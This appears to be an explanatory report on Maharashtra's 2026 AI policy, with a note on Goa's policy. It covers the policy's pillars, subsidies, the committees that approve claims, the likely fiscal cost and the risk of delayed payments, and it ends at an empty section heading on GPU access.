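# Maharashtra's Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026 and Goa's AI policy

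## What Maharashtra approved in April 2026

The Maharashtra Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026 is a plan by the government of Maharashtra, a state in western India, to bring in artificial intelligence (AI) firms and spread the use of AI in the state's industries, public services and administration. The state cabinet approved it on 29 April 2026. The government wants the policy to attract more than Rs 10,000 crore of investment and create more than 150,000 jobs by 2031. Goa, a much smaller state on Maharashtra's southern border, released its own draft AI policy in the same week and launched the final version in October.

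Indian official figures use the lakh (100,000) and the crore (10 million). Rs 10,000 crore is therefore 100 billion rupees, which is how Indian Infrastructure's *Maharashtra approves AI policy with Rs 100 billion investment target* gave the sum, and the "1.5 lakh jobs" in Indian papers are 150,000 jobs. A lakh crore is a trillion.

Maharashtra, whose capital is Mumbai, has the largest economy of any Indian state. The state's Economic Survey, as NewsDrum reported in March 2026, put output at Rs 46.22 lakh crore in 2024-25 and forecast Rs 51 lakh crore for the following year. Maharashtra produces about 14% of India's GDP, followed by Tamil Nadu with 9.4%. PRS Legislative Research's *Maharashtra Budget Analysis 2026-27* attributes 63% of the state's economy to services, 24% to manufacturing and 13% to agriculture. The investment target of Rs 10,000 crore over roughly five years is modest for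 an economy of that size. It equals about 0.2% of one year's output, or 1.3% of the Rs 769,467 crore that the state government plans to spend in 2026-27.

### The cabinet meeting

Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis, who heads the state government, chaired the meeting in Mumbai, the state broadcaster reported that evening in News On AIR's *Maharashtra Government Announces Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026 to Boost Investment and Jobs* (2026). Ashish Shelar, the minister for electronics, information technology and AI, is in charge of the policy. Fadnavis argued that AI will reshape about 70% of jobs in the coming years and that the government should therefore revise the policy from time to time. The Hitavada's *Mah announces AI policy, envisages Rs 10,000 cr investment* (2026), the fullest newspaper account, gives the 70% figure without citing a study. The promise of revision matters more to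 firms than the figure, since the terms of April 2026 may change well before 2031.

At the same meeting, the ministers also approved a chair named after B. R. Ambedkar at the London School of Economics, a drive to plant 300 crore (3 billion) saplings, scholarships for disabled students and an electricity grid project called MAGESTIC. The World Bank loan reported that day is for the grid project, but it could easily be mistaken for AI funding because some outlets put both decisions in one headline, such as Lokmat Times' *Maha Cabinet clears AI policy, green energy usage capacity strengthening project*. The grid project costs Rs 12,303 crore, and the state plans to borrow Rs 8,616 crore (about 70%) from the World Bank, according to Hindusthan Samachar's *MAGESTIC scheme for green energy in Maharashtra*. CSIS's *States Weekly* (2026), a Washington think tank's digest of Indian state policy,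 also lists the grid scheme and the AI policy as separate approvals.

This account of the AI policy is based on agency and newspaper reports of the government's statement after the meeting, not on the policy's text. A press statement gives totals and ceilings ("up to 20 per cent"), but definitions, qualifying dates and exclusions belong in the formal order, which anyone planning to use the policy would need to check.

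### What a state policy can and cannot do

In India, a state "policy" like this is an executive decision, not an Act passed by the legislature. The cabinet approves the policy, the responsible department puts it into effect through a written order called a Government Resolution (GR), and the money comes from the budget that the legislature approves each year. For example, Maharashtra notified its renewable energy policy through a GR dated 18 March 2026, according to the law firm JSA (2026).

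Other GRs are much narrower in scope. Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Clears ₹11.26 Cr Sarvam AI Deployment For Govt Departments* describes one from August 2026 that let departments use products of the Indian company Sarvam AI. It specified details as small as a charge of Rs 3 a minute for a trial in which an AI agent phones tuberculosis patients, and it settled which department would pay. Unlike cabinet approval of a policy, such an order commits money to a particular purchase. Much of the confusion about what Maharashtra has done on AI comes from treating the two as equal.

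The date the cabinet approved the AI policy is certain, but the date of the GR is less so. *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects* (2026), a Press Trust of India report carried by Free Press Journal, dates the policy's announcement to 6 May, a week after the cabinet met. The department may have issued the GR that day. A company planning a claim should obtain the GR before it spends anything, because the date from which spending counts may well depend on it.

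A policy in this form binds the departments that answer to the cabinet and offers benefits to firms that apply for them. It does not regulate private AI developers. A company that trains a language model in Pune without seeking a subsidy cannot be fined under the policy, even if it tests the model carelessly. The state can still impose requirements on private firms indirectly, through subsidy conditions or the contracts under which departments buy AI.

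The benefits are weaker than statutory rights because a later cabinet can amend or end the policy. Some benefits also need a further legal step. To waive stamp duty, the tax on property deeds and other legal documents, for example, the government has to make an order under the Maharashtra Stamp Act. Companies have some protection in court. In *Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1979), India's Supreme Court held a state government to a sales-tax exemption it had promised a company, because the company had built a factory in reliance on the promise. Judges have since released governments from such promises where they saw an overriding public interest, so companies can fall back on this protection but would be unwise to base an investment plan on it.

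India's central government holds most of the power to regulate AI itself. The Constitution has separate lists of subjects for Parliament, for the states and for both to share. AI is on none of them, and unlisted subjects fall to Parliament. The statutes that affect AI firms most directly, the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, are central laws. States control the police, public health, agriculture and land, and they share education and electricity with the centre. Maharashtra can therefore subsidise a data centre's electricity bill and decide how its own hospitals use AI, but its authority to license AI models would be doubtful.

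The central government's electronics and IT ministry launched the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) explains that the guidelines rest on seven principles, or "sutras", and put innovation ahead of restraint. They also recommend new national bodies, including an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute. The material on the Maharashtra policy shows no sign that the state wants to duplicate these bodies, and the state's ethical framework concerns its own departments.

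### The national programme behind it, and whose money is whose

Maharashtra modelled its policy on the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's programme for AI computing, data, skills and startups. The Union cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. The exact figure comes from Ujiyari (2026), an exam-preparation site and a weak source, but it is consistent with the central government's figure of more than Rs 10,300 crore in the Press Information Bureau's *एआई के साथ बदलता भारत* (2025). That document also gives a figure of 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips used to train and run AI models. The mission's initial target was 10,000.

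Elsewhere, the mission's progress consists largely of approvals. In July 2026 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister in the electronics and IT ministry, told the lower house of Parliament that officials had approved 58 AI centres of excellence and 543 data labs, identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, and awarded 686 fellowships, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). The AI Safety Institute was still being set up. An approved centre may not yet be open, which also matters when assessing Maharashtra's own centres.

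Maharashtra hopes to attract Rs 10,000 crore from other investors, while the mission's similarly sized budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore is public money that the central government plans to spend. The Hitavada's opening line, that the policy "envisages an investment", could mean either public spending or outside investment, but the government's statement later in the article refers to attracting the sum. Hindusthan Samachar's *Maharashtra announces its AI policy* and News On AIR's *Maharashtra announces AI Policy 2026 to boost industry, governance and public services* (2026) also refer to attracting it. Fadnavis used the same verb a month later at Mumbai Tech Week, a technology conference, according to News On AIR's *Maharashtra govt to create AI Innovation Regions across the state* (2026).

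Maharashtra's own spending is much harder to estimate because the reported statement has no total. The only lump sum of state money in it is Rs 250 crore, half of a planned Rs 500 crore venture fund for AI startups. The rest depends on how many firms apply and what they buy. The main incentive is a subsidy of up to 20% on fixed capital investment, meaning lasting assets such as buildings and machinery. If the whole Rs 10,000 crore were invested in such assets and every investor received the maximum, the subsidy would cost the state Rs 2,000 crore. It would cost far less if much of the money went into salaries, software or rented computing.

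### The seven pillars

The government arranged its plans under seven headings, which it calls pillars. Combining the accounts in The Hitavada and Hindusthan Samachar gives this list:

1. **Infrastructure:** at least 2,000 GPUs, a shared "Compute-as-a-Service" platform for government departments, and AI cities in five innovation zones.
2. **Local data:** datasets in Marathi (the state's main language), regional dialects and tribal languages, and a State AI Data Exchange with a link to AIKosh, the national dataset platform.
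3. **Skills:** an advanced AI training centre, MCAT, as a joint venture of industry and academic institutions.
4. **Small firms:** support of up to 20% of the cost of adopting AI for 5,000 micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs), and a central "Maha AI Tools Hub".
5. **Startups:** 12 incubators, with grants of up to Rs 1 crore per startup and up to Rs 1.25 crore for startups led by women.
6. **Centres of Excellence:** one each for health, agriculture, education, urban development, Marathi language and culture, and finance and revenue.
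7. **Ethical AI:** a permanent framework for responsible use, with a compulsory "AI readiness audit" of every department each year.

A new body, the Maharashtra AI Mission, is to run the programmes. Several targets apply across the pillars: training for 200,000 young people and professionals, 50 AI tools and use cases for industry, and at least one AI "unicorn", a private startup worth a billion dollars or more. The incentives for large investors, such as the capital subsidy and cheaper electricity for ten years, are separate from the pillars.

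Most of this follows the national mission, which also has seven components: computing, an innovation centre, datasets, application development, skills, startup finance, and safe and trusted AI. Maharashtra's clearest addition is the money for MSMEs, which have no component of their own in the national scheme. Because the two programmes are similar, the central programme's existing practice is a reasonable but uncertain guide to what state officials intend where Maharashtra's rules are vague.

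Some figures and names in the English reports need correcting. Hindusthan Samachar reports that the government and industry will each put Rs 2,500 crore into the venture fund, which cannot be right because the whole fund is Rs 500 crore. The Hitavada's figure of Rs 250 crore from the state is consistent with that total. The Hitavada reports that the data exchange will connect to a central "AI Fund", a partial translation of AIKosh (*kosh* means a treasury or store). The "spatial data" in Hindusthan Samachar's account of the second pillar is almost certainly "local data", as The Hitavada has it, because the datasets are collections of language, not maps.

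Shelar also said that Maharashtra would be the first Indian state with a separate framework for ethical AI. That is doubtful, because Ujiyari's comparison of state policies includes a Safe and Ethical AI Policy that Tamil Nadu adopted in 2020. Shelar may have meant something narrower, perhaps the compulsory yearly audit. Maharashtra was not early to AI policy in general either. Kawale (2026), in the newspaper Business Standard, counted it as one of five states with an AI policy and noted that Odisha had already issued detailed guidelines in March for carrying out its own.

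### From approval to December 2026

Maharashtra already had an AI policy for one sector, farming, which the cabinet approved in June 2025 and which is known as MahaAgri-AI. The general policy of April 2026 had no known decision-making structure for six months, until a GR of 28 October created three committees, one of which approves incentives. The first report of money for particular centres came on 4 December, in the Marathi daily Prahaar. Its article *AI revolution gains momentum in Maharashtra* (2026, in Marathi) reported Rs 24 crore for three centres that the state plans to set up in Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur.

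Goa's Department of Information and Publicity (2026) announced a draft of the state's AI policy in a press release of 30 April, and Hindustan Times' *Goa launches AI Policy 2026* (2026) reported the launch on 26 October.

| Date | Step | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2024 | Union cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission | Central programme with a budget |
| June 2025 | Maharashtra's cabinet approves MahaAgri-AI | State policy for farming only |
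| November 2025 | Central ministry launches the India AI Governance Guidelines | Guidance |
| 29 April 2026 | Maharashtra's cabinet approves the AI Policy 2026 | Approved |
| 30 April 2026 | Goa announces its draft AI policy, with comments from 4 May | Draft |
| 6 May 2026 | Date of the Maharashtra policy's "announcement" in Free Press Journal | Possibly the policy's own GR; unconfirmed |
| 26 October 2026 | Hindustan Times reports the launch of Goa's policy | Launched |
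| 28 October 2026 | Maharashtra issues a GR creating three committees | Ordered |
| 4 December 2026 | Prahaar reports Rs 24 crore for three AI centres in Maharashtra | Funding reported; centres still to come |

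## How a company claims the incentives

Maharashtra's AI policy has separate benefits for large investors, for small firms that want to use AI, and for startups. The state has had committees to decide on claims since 28 October 2026. News accounts up to early December 2026 give no eligibility criteria, rupee ceiling on the capital subsidy, date from which spending counts, or application form. The electronics, IT and AI department may have set some of these out in the policy's government resolution (GR). The state posts its GRs online, so a company should look there first and then write to the department with any remaining questions.

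Two other Maharashtra schemes give some idea of what the rules may look like: the general industrial policy of 31 December 2025 and a 2025 policy for global capability centres, the offices where multinational companies do their own technology and back-office work. Both have detailed terms and include a capital subsidy at the same 20% rate as the AI policy, but they do not determine what an AI firm will receive.

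### The large investor

The main benefit is a capital subsidy of up to 20% of fixed capital investment. A company with Rs 10 crore of qualifying buildings and machinery could receive at most Rs 2 crore. Officials could pay less, and the cabinet's reported statement does not specify how they would set the rate.

How much a company can claim depends heavily on which assets qualify. For capability centres, machinery includes computers, research equipment, networking hardware and software that the unit uses directly in its operations, according to KPMG's *Maharshtra GCC policy 2025* (2025). Half the cost of retrofitting existing fixtures also counts, but employee costs do not. If the department adopts a similar definition for AI, a company that buys its own GPUs can include them. A company that rents the same GPUs by the hour probably cannot, because the rent is an operating expense, even if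 the company does the same work and pays a similar amount.

Both 2025 schemes also cap the subsidy in rupees. KPMG puts the cap at Rs 10 crore for a small capability centre and Rs 20 crore for a medium one. Under the industrial policy, the state pays the 20% subsidy only to certain MSMEs, such as those in favoured sectors with export or circular-economy projects. The cap is Rs 25 crore in total and Rs 5 crore in any one year, according to PwC's *Government of Maharashtra notifies the Industries, Investment and Services Policy 2025* (2026).

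For a big project, whether the incentive has a ceiling matters more than the headline rate. At a 20% rate with no ceiling, a Rs 500 crore data centre could collect Rs 100 crore. With a ceiling of Rs 25 crore, it would get back only 5% of its costs, and any investment above Rs 125 crore would earn nothing extra.

The state also plans to waive all stamp duty. Duty on a property sale in a Maharashtra city is typically 5% or more, so a company buying land for Rs 10 crore would save at least Rs 50 lakh. The existing industrial policy sorts talukas (subdivisions of a district) into groups, from A for the most developed to D+ for some of the least. New and expanding units pay no stamp duty in groups C, D and D+, but in groups A and B they get only half off, and only on the first deed for land or a term loan. These terms come from ICAI's *Maharashtra State MSME Policy* (2026), a handbook by India's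 professional body for chartered accountants that relies partly on summaries of the policy. AI companies mostly want to be in and around Mumbai and Pune, where a full waiver would be a real improvement on those terms. A company should get the waiver before it signs the deed, because a refund takes a separate application.

The electricity subsidy is Rs 2 per unit (kilowatt-hour) for ten years. Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Clears ₹10,000 Cr AI Policy* gives the period as "up to 10 years", which could mean that it varies with a project's size or location. The industrial policy's subsidy for new MSMEs is smaller, at Rs 1 per unit for three years, and is available only in less developed areas, with a cap of Rs 1 crore. None of the accounts explains whether the AI subsidy is deducted from the bill or refunded later. They also don't specify whether it covers power that a company generates itself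 or buys directly from a solar or wind farm, which is a practical question for data centres.

The remaining benefits repay money that a company has already spent:

- up to Rs 8 lakh for domestic patents
- up to Rs 10 lakh for international patents
- up to Rs 25 lakh for certification
- up to Rs 25 lakh for rent at international exhibitions

A company that reached all four limits would get Rs 68 lakh, which would help a young firm but is trivial for a data-centre operator. It is unclear whether each limit applies per patent or event, per year, or once for the life of the policy. It is also unclear which certificates count. An information-security certificate is an obvious candidate, but a company should ask before paying an auditor in the hope of a subsidy.

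Grant Thornton's *Maharashtra Industries, Investment and Services policy 2025* lists the industrial policy's own limits for patents and certification. The table compares the main terms.

| Benefit | AI policy, as reported | Industrial policy of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy | Up to 20%; no ceiling reported | 20% for certain MSMEs, up to Rs 25 crore |
| Stamp duty | Full waiver | Full waiver in less developed areas, half in groups A and B |
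| Electricity | Rs 2 a unit for ten years | Rs 1 a unit for three years in less developed areas, up to Rs 1 crore |
| Domestic patents | Up to Rs 8 lakh | Up to Rs 2 lakh |
| International patents | Up to Rs 10 lakh | Up to Rs 10 lakh |
| Certification | Up to Rs 25 lakh | 75% of cost, up to Rs 1 lakh for good manufacturing practice or hallmarking |
| State goods and services tax (SGST) | No refund reported | Refund on first sales within Maharashtra, within a ceiling |

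The tax refund in the last row matters to anyone who makes goods. A company that builds AI-equipped medical devices in a poor district and sells them within the state might gain more from the refund than from anything in the AI policy.

### What Rs 50 crore of investment would earn

Suppose a company puts Rs 50 crore into qualifying assets and its site draws a steady 1 megawatt of power.

- **Capital subsidy:** 20% of Rs 50 crore is Rs 10 crore.
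- **Electricity used:** 1,000 kilowatts for 8,760 hours is 87.6 lakh units a year.
- **Electricity subsidy:** at Rs 2 a unit, that is about Rs 1.75 crore a year, or Rs 17.5 crore over ten years.

The two subsidies total at most Rs 27.5 crore, or 55% of the original investment, and most of it arrives slowly. At a discount rate of 10% a year, ten years of electricity subsidy are worth about Rs 10.8 crore at the start, roughly the same as the capital subsidy. The electricity subsidy is also proportional to the load, so a software office with the same Rs 50 crore of assets but a load of only 200 kilowatts would receive about Rs 35 lakh a year from it.

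An overall limit could reduce the total further. According to ICAI, the industrial policy limits an MSME manufacturer's total incentives to 30% of fixed capital investment in group A areas, 40% in B and 50% in C, rising to 100% in districts with no industry. If the department wrote the same limits into the AI policy, the company in the example could receive at most Rs 15 crore in a group A area. With an annual limit like the industrial policy's Rs 5 crore, it would also wait two years for its capital subsidy. A finance director should therefore treat Rs 27.5 crore as the best case and test whether the project still works with Rs 15 crore or with no incentives at all.

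A very large project might do better under Maharashtra's industrial policy than under the AI policy. The industrial policy allows customised incentives for "mega" and "ultra-mega" projects, and ministers decide on them directly. On 26 May 2026, a cabinet sub-committee under Fadnavis approved proposals worth Rs 89,731 crore, about nine times the AI policy's investment target, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Government Approves Rs 89,731 Crore Mega Projects in High-Tech Sectors* (2026). The high-technology proposals included coal gasification, solar modules and battery materials. A company planning a data centre worth thousands of crores should ask about this route before applying under the AI policy.

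### The small or medium firm

Maharashtra plans to help 5,000 MSMEs with the cost of adopting AI. The Hitavada describes the support as "up to 20 per cent", while *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy 2026 Targeting ₹10,000 Cr Investment* (Mhamunkar, 2026) gives a flat 20%. The Hitavada's wording is the safer basis for a budget because the newspaper quotes the official statement at length. On that wording, a textile firm that spends Rs 15 lakh on software to forecast orders would receive at most Rs 3 lakh.

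India's central law classifies firms by their turnover and their investment in plant, machinery or equipment. The investment limit is Rs 2.5 crore for a micro enterprise, Rs 25 crore for a small one and Rs 125 crore for a medium one. ICAI describes these investment limits as the state's own, but PwC finds that the state's industrial policy follows the central definition. The company in the worked example has Rs 50 crore of assets, so it could well be an MSME too. It would then need to find out whether the same computers can earn both the capital subsidy and the support for AI costs.

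An MSME must also register on Udyam, the central government's online register, to receive government benefits. Maharashtra had 63.85 lakh registered firms in December 2025, according to ICAI, which cites the state's Economic Survey. The 5,000 places for support amount to about one for every 1,277 registered firms. Micro enterprises make up 62.12 lakh of the total, and many of them are too small to buy much AI. Even if only small and medium enterprises applied, there would be about one place for every 35.

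The method of selection therefore matters greatly, but the accounts do not describe it. If officials take claims in order of arrival, firms with an accountant and a ready quotation will fill the list early. Quotas by district or industry would spread the money more widely but take longer to run. Either way, a firm can prepare by registering on Udyam, getting a written quotation that separates software, equipment and training, and recording how it does the work now. It should wait to buy until it knows the qualifying date.

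"AI implementation cost" could also mean several things. A small firm usually pays for AI through a monthly subscription, often along with a consultant's fee and some staff time. A rule covering only purchases would exclude most of that spending, and including subscriptions would require specifying how long they are covered.

The industrial policy may pay more for equipment. It includes a 50% subsidy on additional capital equipment for upgrading technology, up to Rs 25 lakh over five years. For example, a factory might spend Rs 40 lakh on a camera system to detect defects, with Rs 30 lakh going to equipment and Rs 10 lakh to software and training. It could claim at most Rs 8 lakh under the AI policy, but up to Rs 15 lakh under the industrial policy if officials accepted the cameras as a technology upgrade and the factory could wait for the instalments.

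The policy also provides for a central platform for MSMEs, the Maha AI Tools Hub. No report up to early December describes the hub as open, and there is no public description of how it would work. Its name suggests a catalogue, which could list the 50 AI tools and use cases for industry that the policy targets, but the state has not confirmed the connection. Small firms need to know whether the subsidy will cover only products in the hub, because if it does, a firm that has already chosen a supplier may not be able to claim it for that supplier's product.

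### The startup

Startups can seek a grant or an investment from a venture fund. A grant does not have to be repaid and does not reduce the founders' ownership. A venture fund normally takes shares in return for its investment, and its managers choose which companies to back.

The grants, worth up to Rs 1 crore per startup, are linked to 12 planned AI incubators, which give young companies workspace, advice and contacts. Mhamunkar describes the incubators as offering the assistance, which suggests that founders would apply to an incubator rather than to the department. As far as the reports show, the state has not announced who will host the incubators, where they will be or how many startups each would take. Founders who mainly need computing power may also want to follow the state's plan for shared GPUs, because Rs 1 crore does not buy many of the most advanced chips.

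Reports conflict on the assistance for startups led by women. The Hitavada and Hindusthan Samachar both give a maximum of Rs 1.25 crore, together with 25% additional assistance. Deccan Chronicle reports additional assistance of up to Rs 2.5 crore, plus a further 25%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because adding 25% to the ordinary grant of Rs 1 crore gives exactly Rs 1.25 crore. Deccan Chronicle's figure is ten times the Rs 0.25 crore increase, which is consistent with a misplaced decimal point. An extra payment two and a half times the basic grant would also be odd.

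The wording could mean that the 25% comes on top of Rs 1.25 crore, for a total of about Rs 1.56 crore, but a founder should budget for Rs 1.25 crore. She should also check whether "women-led" refers to shareholding, the post of chief executive or both.

The state plans to supply half of the Rs 500 crore venture fund and, Deccan Chronicle reports, expects the private sector to match it. Before investors commit that Rs 250 crore, they will want to know who manages the fund and whether officials can influence its choices. A venture fund in India normally has to register with the securities regulator, SEBI, before it raises money. Registration and the appointment of a manager would be the first solid signs that startups can approach the fund. At Rs 5 crore per investment, the full fund could back at most 100 companies, and fewer after fees and follow-on rounds.

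An AI startup may also qualify for help from another department. In August 2025 the cabinet approved a general startup policy aimed at recognising 50,000 startups in five years, according to The Week's *Maharashtra cabinet unveils startup policy to nurture entrepreneurs* (2025). The skills and employment department wrote the policy, and the Maharashtra State Innovation Society carries it out. The society already repays startups 80% of their patent costs, up to Rs 2 lakh for a domestic application and Rs 10 lakh for an international one, according to Startup India's *Maharashtra State Report*.

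A startup that spends Rs 5 lakh on a domestic patent would get Rs 2 lakh from the society. The AI policy might cover the whole amount if it repays costs in full up to its limit of Rs 8 lakh. However, only the society's scheme is operating, so a founder with a filing deadline should probably use it.

### From proposal to approval

The order of 28 October 2026 sets out how a proposal moves through the government. Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects, Approve Incentives* (2026) has the fullest account of the process.

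| Committee | Chair and reported members | Work | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Committee | Not reported | Checks technical compliance and eligibility, recommends suitable proposals, monitors approved projects | Not reported |
| Executive Committee | Secretary of the electronics, IT and AI department | Approves incentives and subsidies, coordinates projects across departments, arranges partnerships with AI companies and research institutions | Reviews progress every quarter |
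| State Level Steering Committee | Chief secretary, with senior officials from finance, industries, planning, higher and technical education, revenue, energy, and skills and employment | Sets strategic direction and oversees the policy | Meets at least every six months |

A company will presumably start at the online portal that the order provides for. The portal is reportedly meant to help carry out the policy, which could include taking applications, but the account does not specify this or give an opening date. Maharashtra already has a single-window portal for industrial investors, MAITRI, where the state plans to let companies track their applications. Companies would have less work if the AI portal used the same documents as MAITRI.

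The Technical Committee then examines whether the project is eligible and meets the technical requirements, which for an AI policy must include deciding what counts as AI. A bank's fraud-detection model clearly counts, but an ordinary accounting package with a chatbot added is harder to classify, and suppliers will have good reason to relabel it as AI. If the committee finds the project suitable, it sends a recommendation to the Executive Committee, which makes the decision. The Technical Committee also monitors the project afterwards, so officials are likely to ask the company for evidence after approval as well as before.

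The Steering Committee, which includes the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, does not appear to decide individual claims. It matters to applicants because it brings together the departments that deliver the incentives. The revenue department handles stamp duty, the energy department handles electricity, and the finance department releases cash. The IT secretary's committee can approve an incentive, but each of these departments may have to act before the company benefits. If one of them is slow, the next Steering Committee meeting may be six months away, and that is the only one of the three panels on which all three departments are known to sit.

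There is no reported deadline for a decision or procedure for appealing a refusal. The Executive Committee reviews progress quarterly, but it may approve proposals more often.

While the rules are missing, the practice of other schemes is the best guide to preparation. Maharashtra has in the past required companies to complete what it calls effective steps, such as taking possession of land or premises, before they qualify, ICAI notes. The industrial policy also has time limits for completing an investment. ICAI advises companies to keep their classes of assets separate in their accounts and to maintain a digital file for the policy. Before committing money, a company should ask the department to answer these questions in writing:

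- From what date does spending count, and must approval come first?
- Do GPUs, software and rented computing qualify?
- Is there a rupee ceiling for each project or each year?
- How many jobs must the company create, and how many of them must go to local people?
- Can it combine the benefit with one from another scheme?
- On what date does the state pay, and after what proof?

### What the state could owe

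A per-project ceiling could sharply cut the maximum capital subsidy of Rs 2,000 crore, depending on the size of the projects. With a ceiling of Rs 25 crore, for example, the state would spend Rs 500 crore on twenty projects of Rs 500 crore each, but the full Rs 2,000 crore on eighty projects of Rs 125 crore each.

The other benefits have no announced totals, so the table uses rough assumptions to show which could become expensive. It scales up the worked example for electricity and uses round numbers for small firms and startups.

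| Benefit | Assumption | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy | All Rs 10,000 crore qualifies at 20% | Rs 2,000 crore |
| Electricity | 1 megawatt of steady load for every Rs 50 crore invested | Rs 350 crore a year, or Rs 3,500 crore over ten years |
| MSME support | 5,000 firms each spend Rs 20 lakh on AI | Rs 200 crore |
| Startup grants | Each incubator backs ten startups with Rs 1 crore | Rs 120 crore |
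| Venture fund | The state pays in its full half | Rs 250 crore, some of which may come back |

Under these assumptions, the electricity subsidy costs more than the capital subsidy and lasts longer. A data centre that opened in 2031, the policy's target year, could still receive Rs 2 a unit in 2040. The cost depends on how much of the investment goes into data centres, which use far more power per job than offices do. The state will also lose stamp duty revenue, which nobody can estimate without knowing how much property the companies will buy. Maharashtra wants more than Rs 10,000 crore of investment, and meeting that goal would raise the cost unless the rules set an overall budget.

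Even so, Maharashtra could afford it. The maximum capital subsidy, spread over five years, is Rs 400 crore a year. With Rs 350 crore for electricity, the two largest items would cost about Rs 750 crore a year at their peak. The state paid much more in industrial incentives a decade ago: Rs 2,500 crore in 2014-15, Rs 2,835 crore in 2015-16 and Rs 1,933 crore in 2016-17, according to government figures reported in The Hindu. These figures don't show whether the incentives would bring investment that Maharashtra would not have had anyway. For applicants, the timing of the payments in those years matters more.

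### How claims fail

Maharashtra has paid companies to invest in its less developed regions since 1964 under the Package Scheme of Incentives. The Government of Maharashtra's *Package Scheme of Incentives 2019* (2019) describes a series of amendments, including the 2013 version. After that version's five-year term ended in March 2018, the state still owed companies Rs 1,300 crore under it and a related subsidy scheme, The Hindu reported. Industry representatives met Fadnavis, who was also chief minister then, and threatened to protest.

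Officials gave different reasons for the delay. Some told Fadnavis that the treasury was short of cash. A finance official blamed the industries department for sending claims over late, and said the arrears had been building up since 2013. Fadnavis ordered the industries department to submit the claims, but another official said nothing had happened since. The arrears were about two-thirds of what the state had paid out in 2016-17. Judging by payments in earlier years, companies did receive most of the money due under the scheme, but they could not be sure when it would arrive.

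The AI policy could easily run into the same problem, because the IT department will approve claims but the finance department will presumably have to provide the money. Even if the state pays in full, a subsidy of Rs 10 crore that arrives two years late loses Rs 1.7 crore of its value at a discount rate of 10%. A former president of a regional chamber of commerce told The Hindu that companies under the 2013 scheme had often counted on the money for that year's cash flow and had to hold back their expansion when it did not come. For the same reason, lenders should be wary of treating an approval letter as security.

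There are more recent signs of strain in the state's finances. Thakkar (2025), in *Maharashtra news 80000 crore pending dues stall state projects*, reported that in June 2025 associations of contractors and engineers claimed the government owed them more than Rs 80,000 crore and had not cleared payments properly since January 2024. This is weak evidence about incentives, because the claim comes from people demanding payment and concerns public works. But the government will have to pay subsidies for AI firms from the same cash it uses for such bills.

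India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, regularly examines concessions that state officials have granted, so a company's eligibility can be questioned even after it has received a benefit. The auditor's *Compliance Audit Report on State Revenues for the period ended March 2023* (2025) lists Rs 1.50 crore of stamp duty that Maharashtra failed to collect because of an "irregular concession". An earlier audit, covering 2014 to 2021, criticised the state's industrial land agency for undue concessions and for allotting plots directly to ineligible applicants, according to a summary of the auditor's *Performance audit on role of Maharashtra Industrial Development Corporation* (2023). Neither finding concerns AI subsidies, but both show why a company should want a written decision that gives reasons and cites the rule it satisfied. An official's informal assurance will not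 help much if an auditor objects years later and the state asks for its money back.

Hiring conditions are another likely obstacle. Service companies that claim under the industrial policy must employ a minimum of between 50 and 3,000 people, depending on their category and location, and PwC adds that at least 80% of them must be local. Companies have two years from the start of operations to reach the minimum and must then maintain it throughout the year. Similar conditions would be hard to meet for an AI research office that recruits from all over India, and for a data centre that needs few staff.

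Finally, a company may choose the wrong scheme or claim for the same expense twice. An AI software firm might come under the AI policy, the industrial policy, the capability-centre policy, the startup policy or the state's 2023 IT policy, and different departments run them. Subsidy rules commonly forbid two payments for one cost, so the firm should compare the schemes before applying. For example, a company with 200 engineers in a rented office in Pune owns little besides laptops, so a 20% capital subsidy would bring it almost nothing. The industrial policy can cover up to half the rent of qualifying service companies, with a limit of Rs 20 crore in group A and B areas, but only for the first 20 units in each district over five years. If the company provides one of that policy's priority services, it may do best to apply there quickly and use the AI policy only for patents and certification.

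## How users would get computing power and data

Subsidies mostly help firms that can already buy what they need. The Maharashtra policy also promises two shared resources for firms that can't: at least 2,000 GPUs, which users would book through a Compute-as-a-Service platform, and a State AI Data Exchange. Neither was open in early December 2026. Press reports up to then include no tender, supplier or opening date for the GPUs, and Free Press Journal's account of the October order covers only the committees and an online portal.

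The state opened a disaster-recovery data centre in Nagpur on 30 November to keep government systems running if the main site fails. Fadnavis called it the digital foundation of a developed Maharashtra, according to the Hindi news outlet Swarnim Pradesh (2026). The report does not mention GPUs, so there is no basis for counting the site towards the 2,000.

### Who the GPUs are for

The government has described the users in two ways. In the April statement, the platform was for all government departments, and Mhamunkar added government institutions. In May, Fadnavis told Mumbai Tech Week that the 2,000 GPUs would serve startups, innovators and researchers, News On AIR reported. The state could serve both groups, but their needs differ. A health department that runs a telephone service for patients needs a few GPUs around the clock, all year, on systems secure enough for medical records. A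 university team may want 500 GPUs for two weeks and then none for months.

Gujarat, the state to the north, has already set the charges for its own GPU service, which took effect in September 2026. Departments, government institutions and government colleges pay nothing, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). The subsidy also covers startups chosen in a state competition when they deploy their products. Other startups can apply for leftover capacity at actual cost plus a 7% fee to Gujarat Informatics Limited, the state company that manages the service. The fee applies to GPU time that the company buys from cloud providers on the IndiaAI Mission's approved list, so Gujarat apparently did not wait for a data centre of its own.

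Maharashtra could copy most of Gujarat's approach, but it would still have to decide who gets priority when a government department and a paying startup want the same chips at the same time. Gujarat has left such details to guidelines that the state company will issue from time to time.

### From a contract to a finished job

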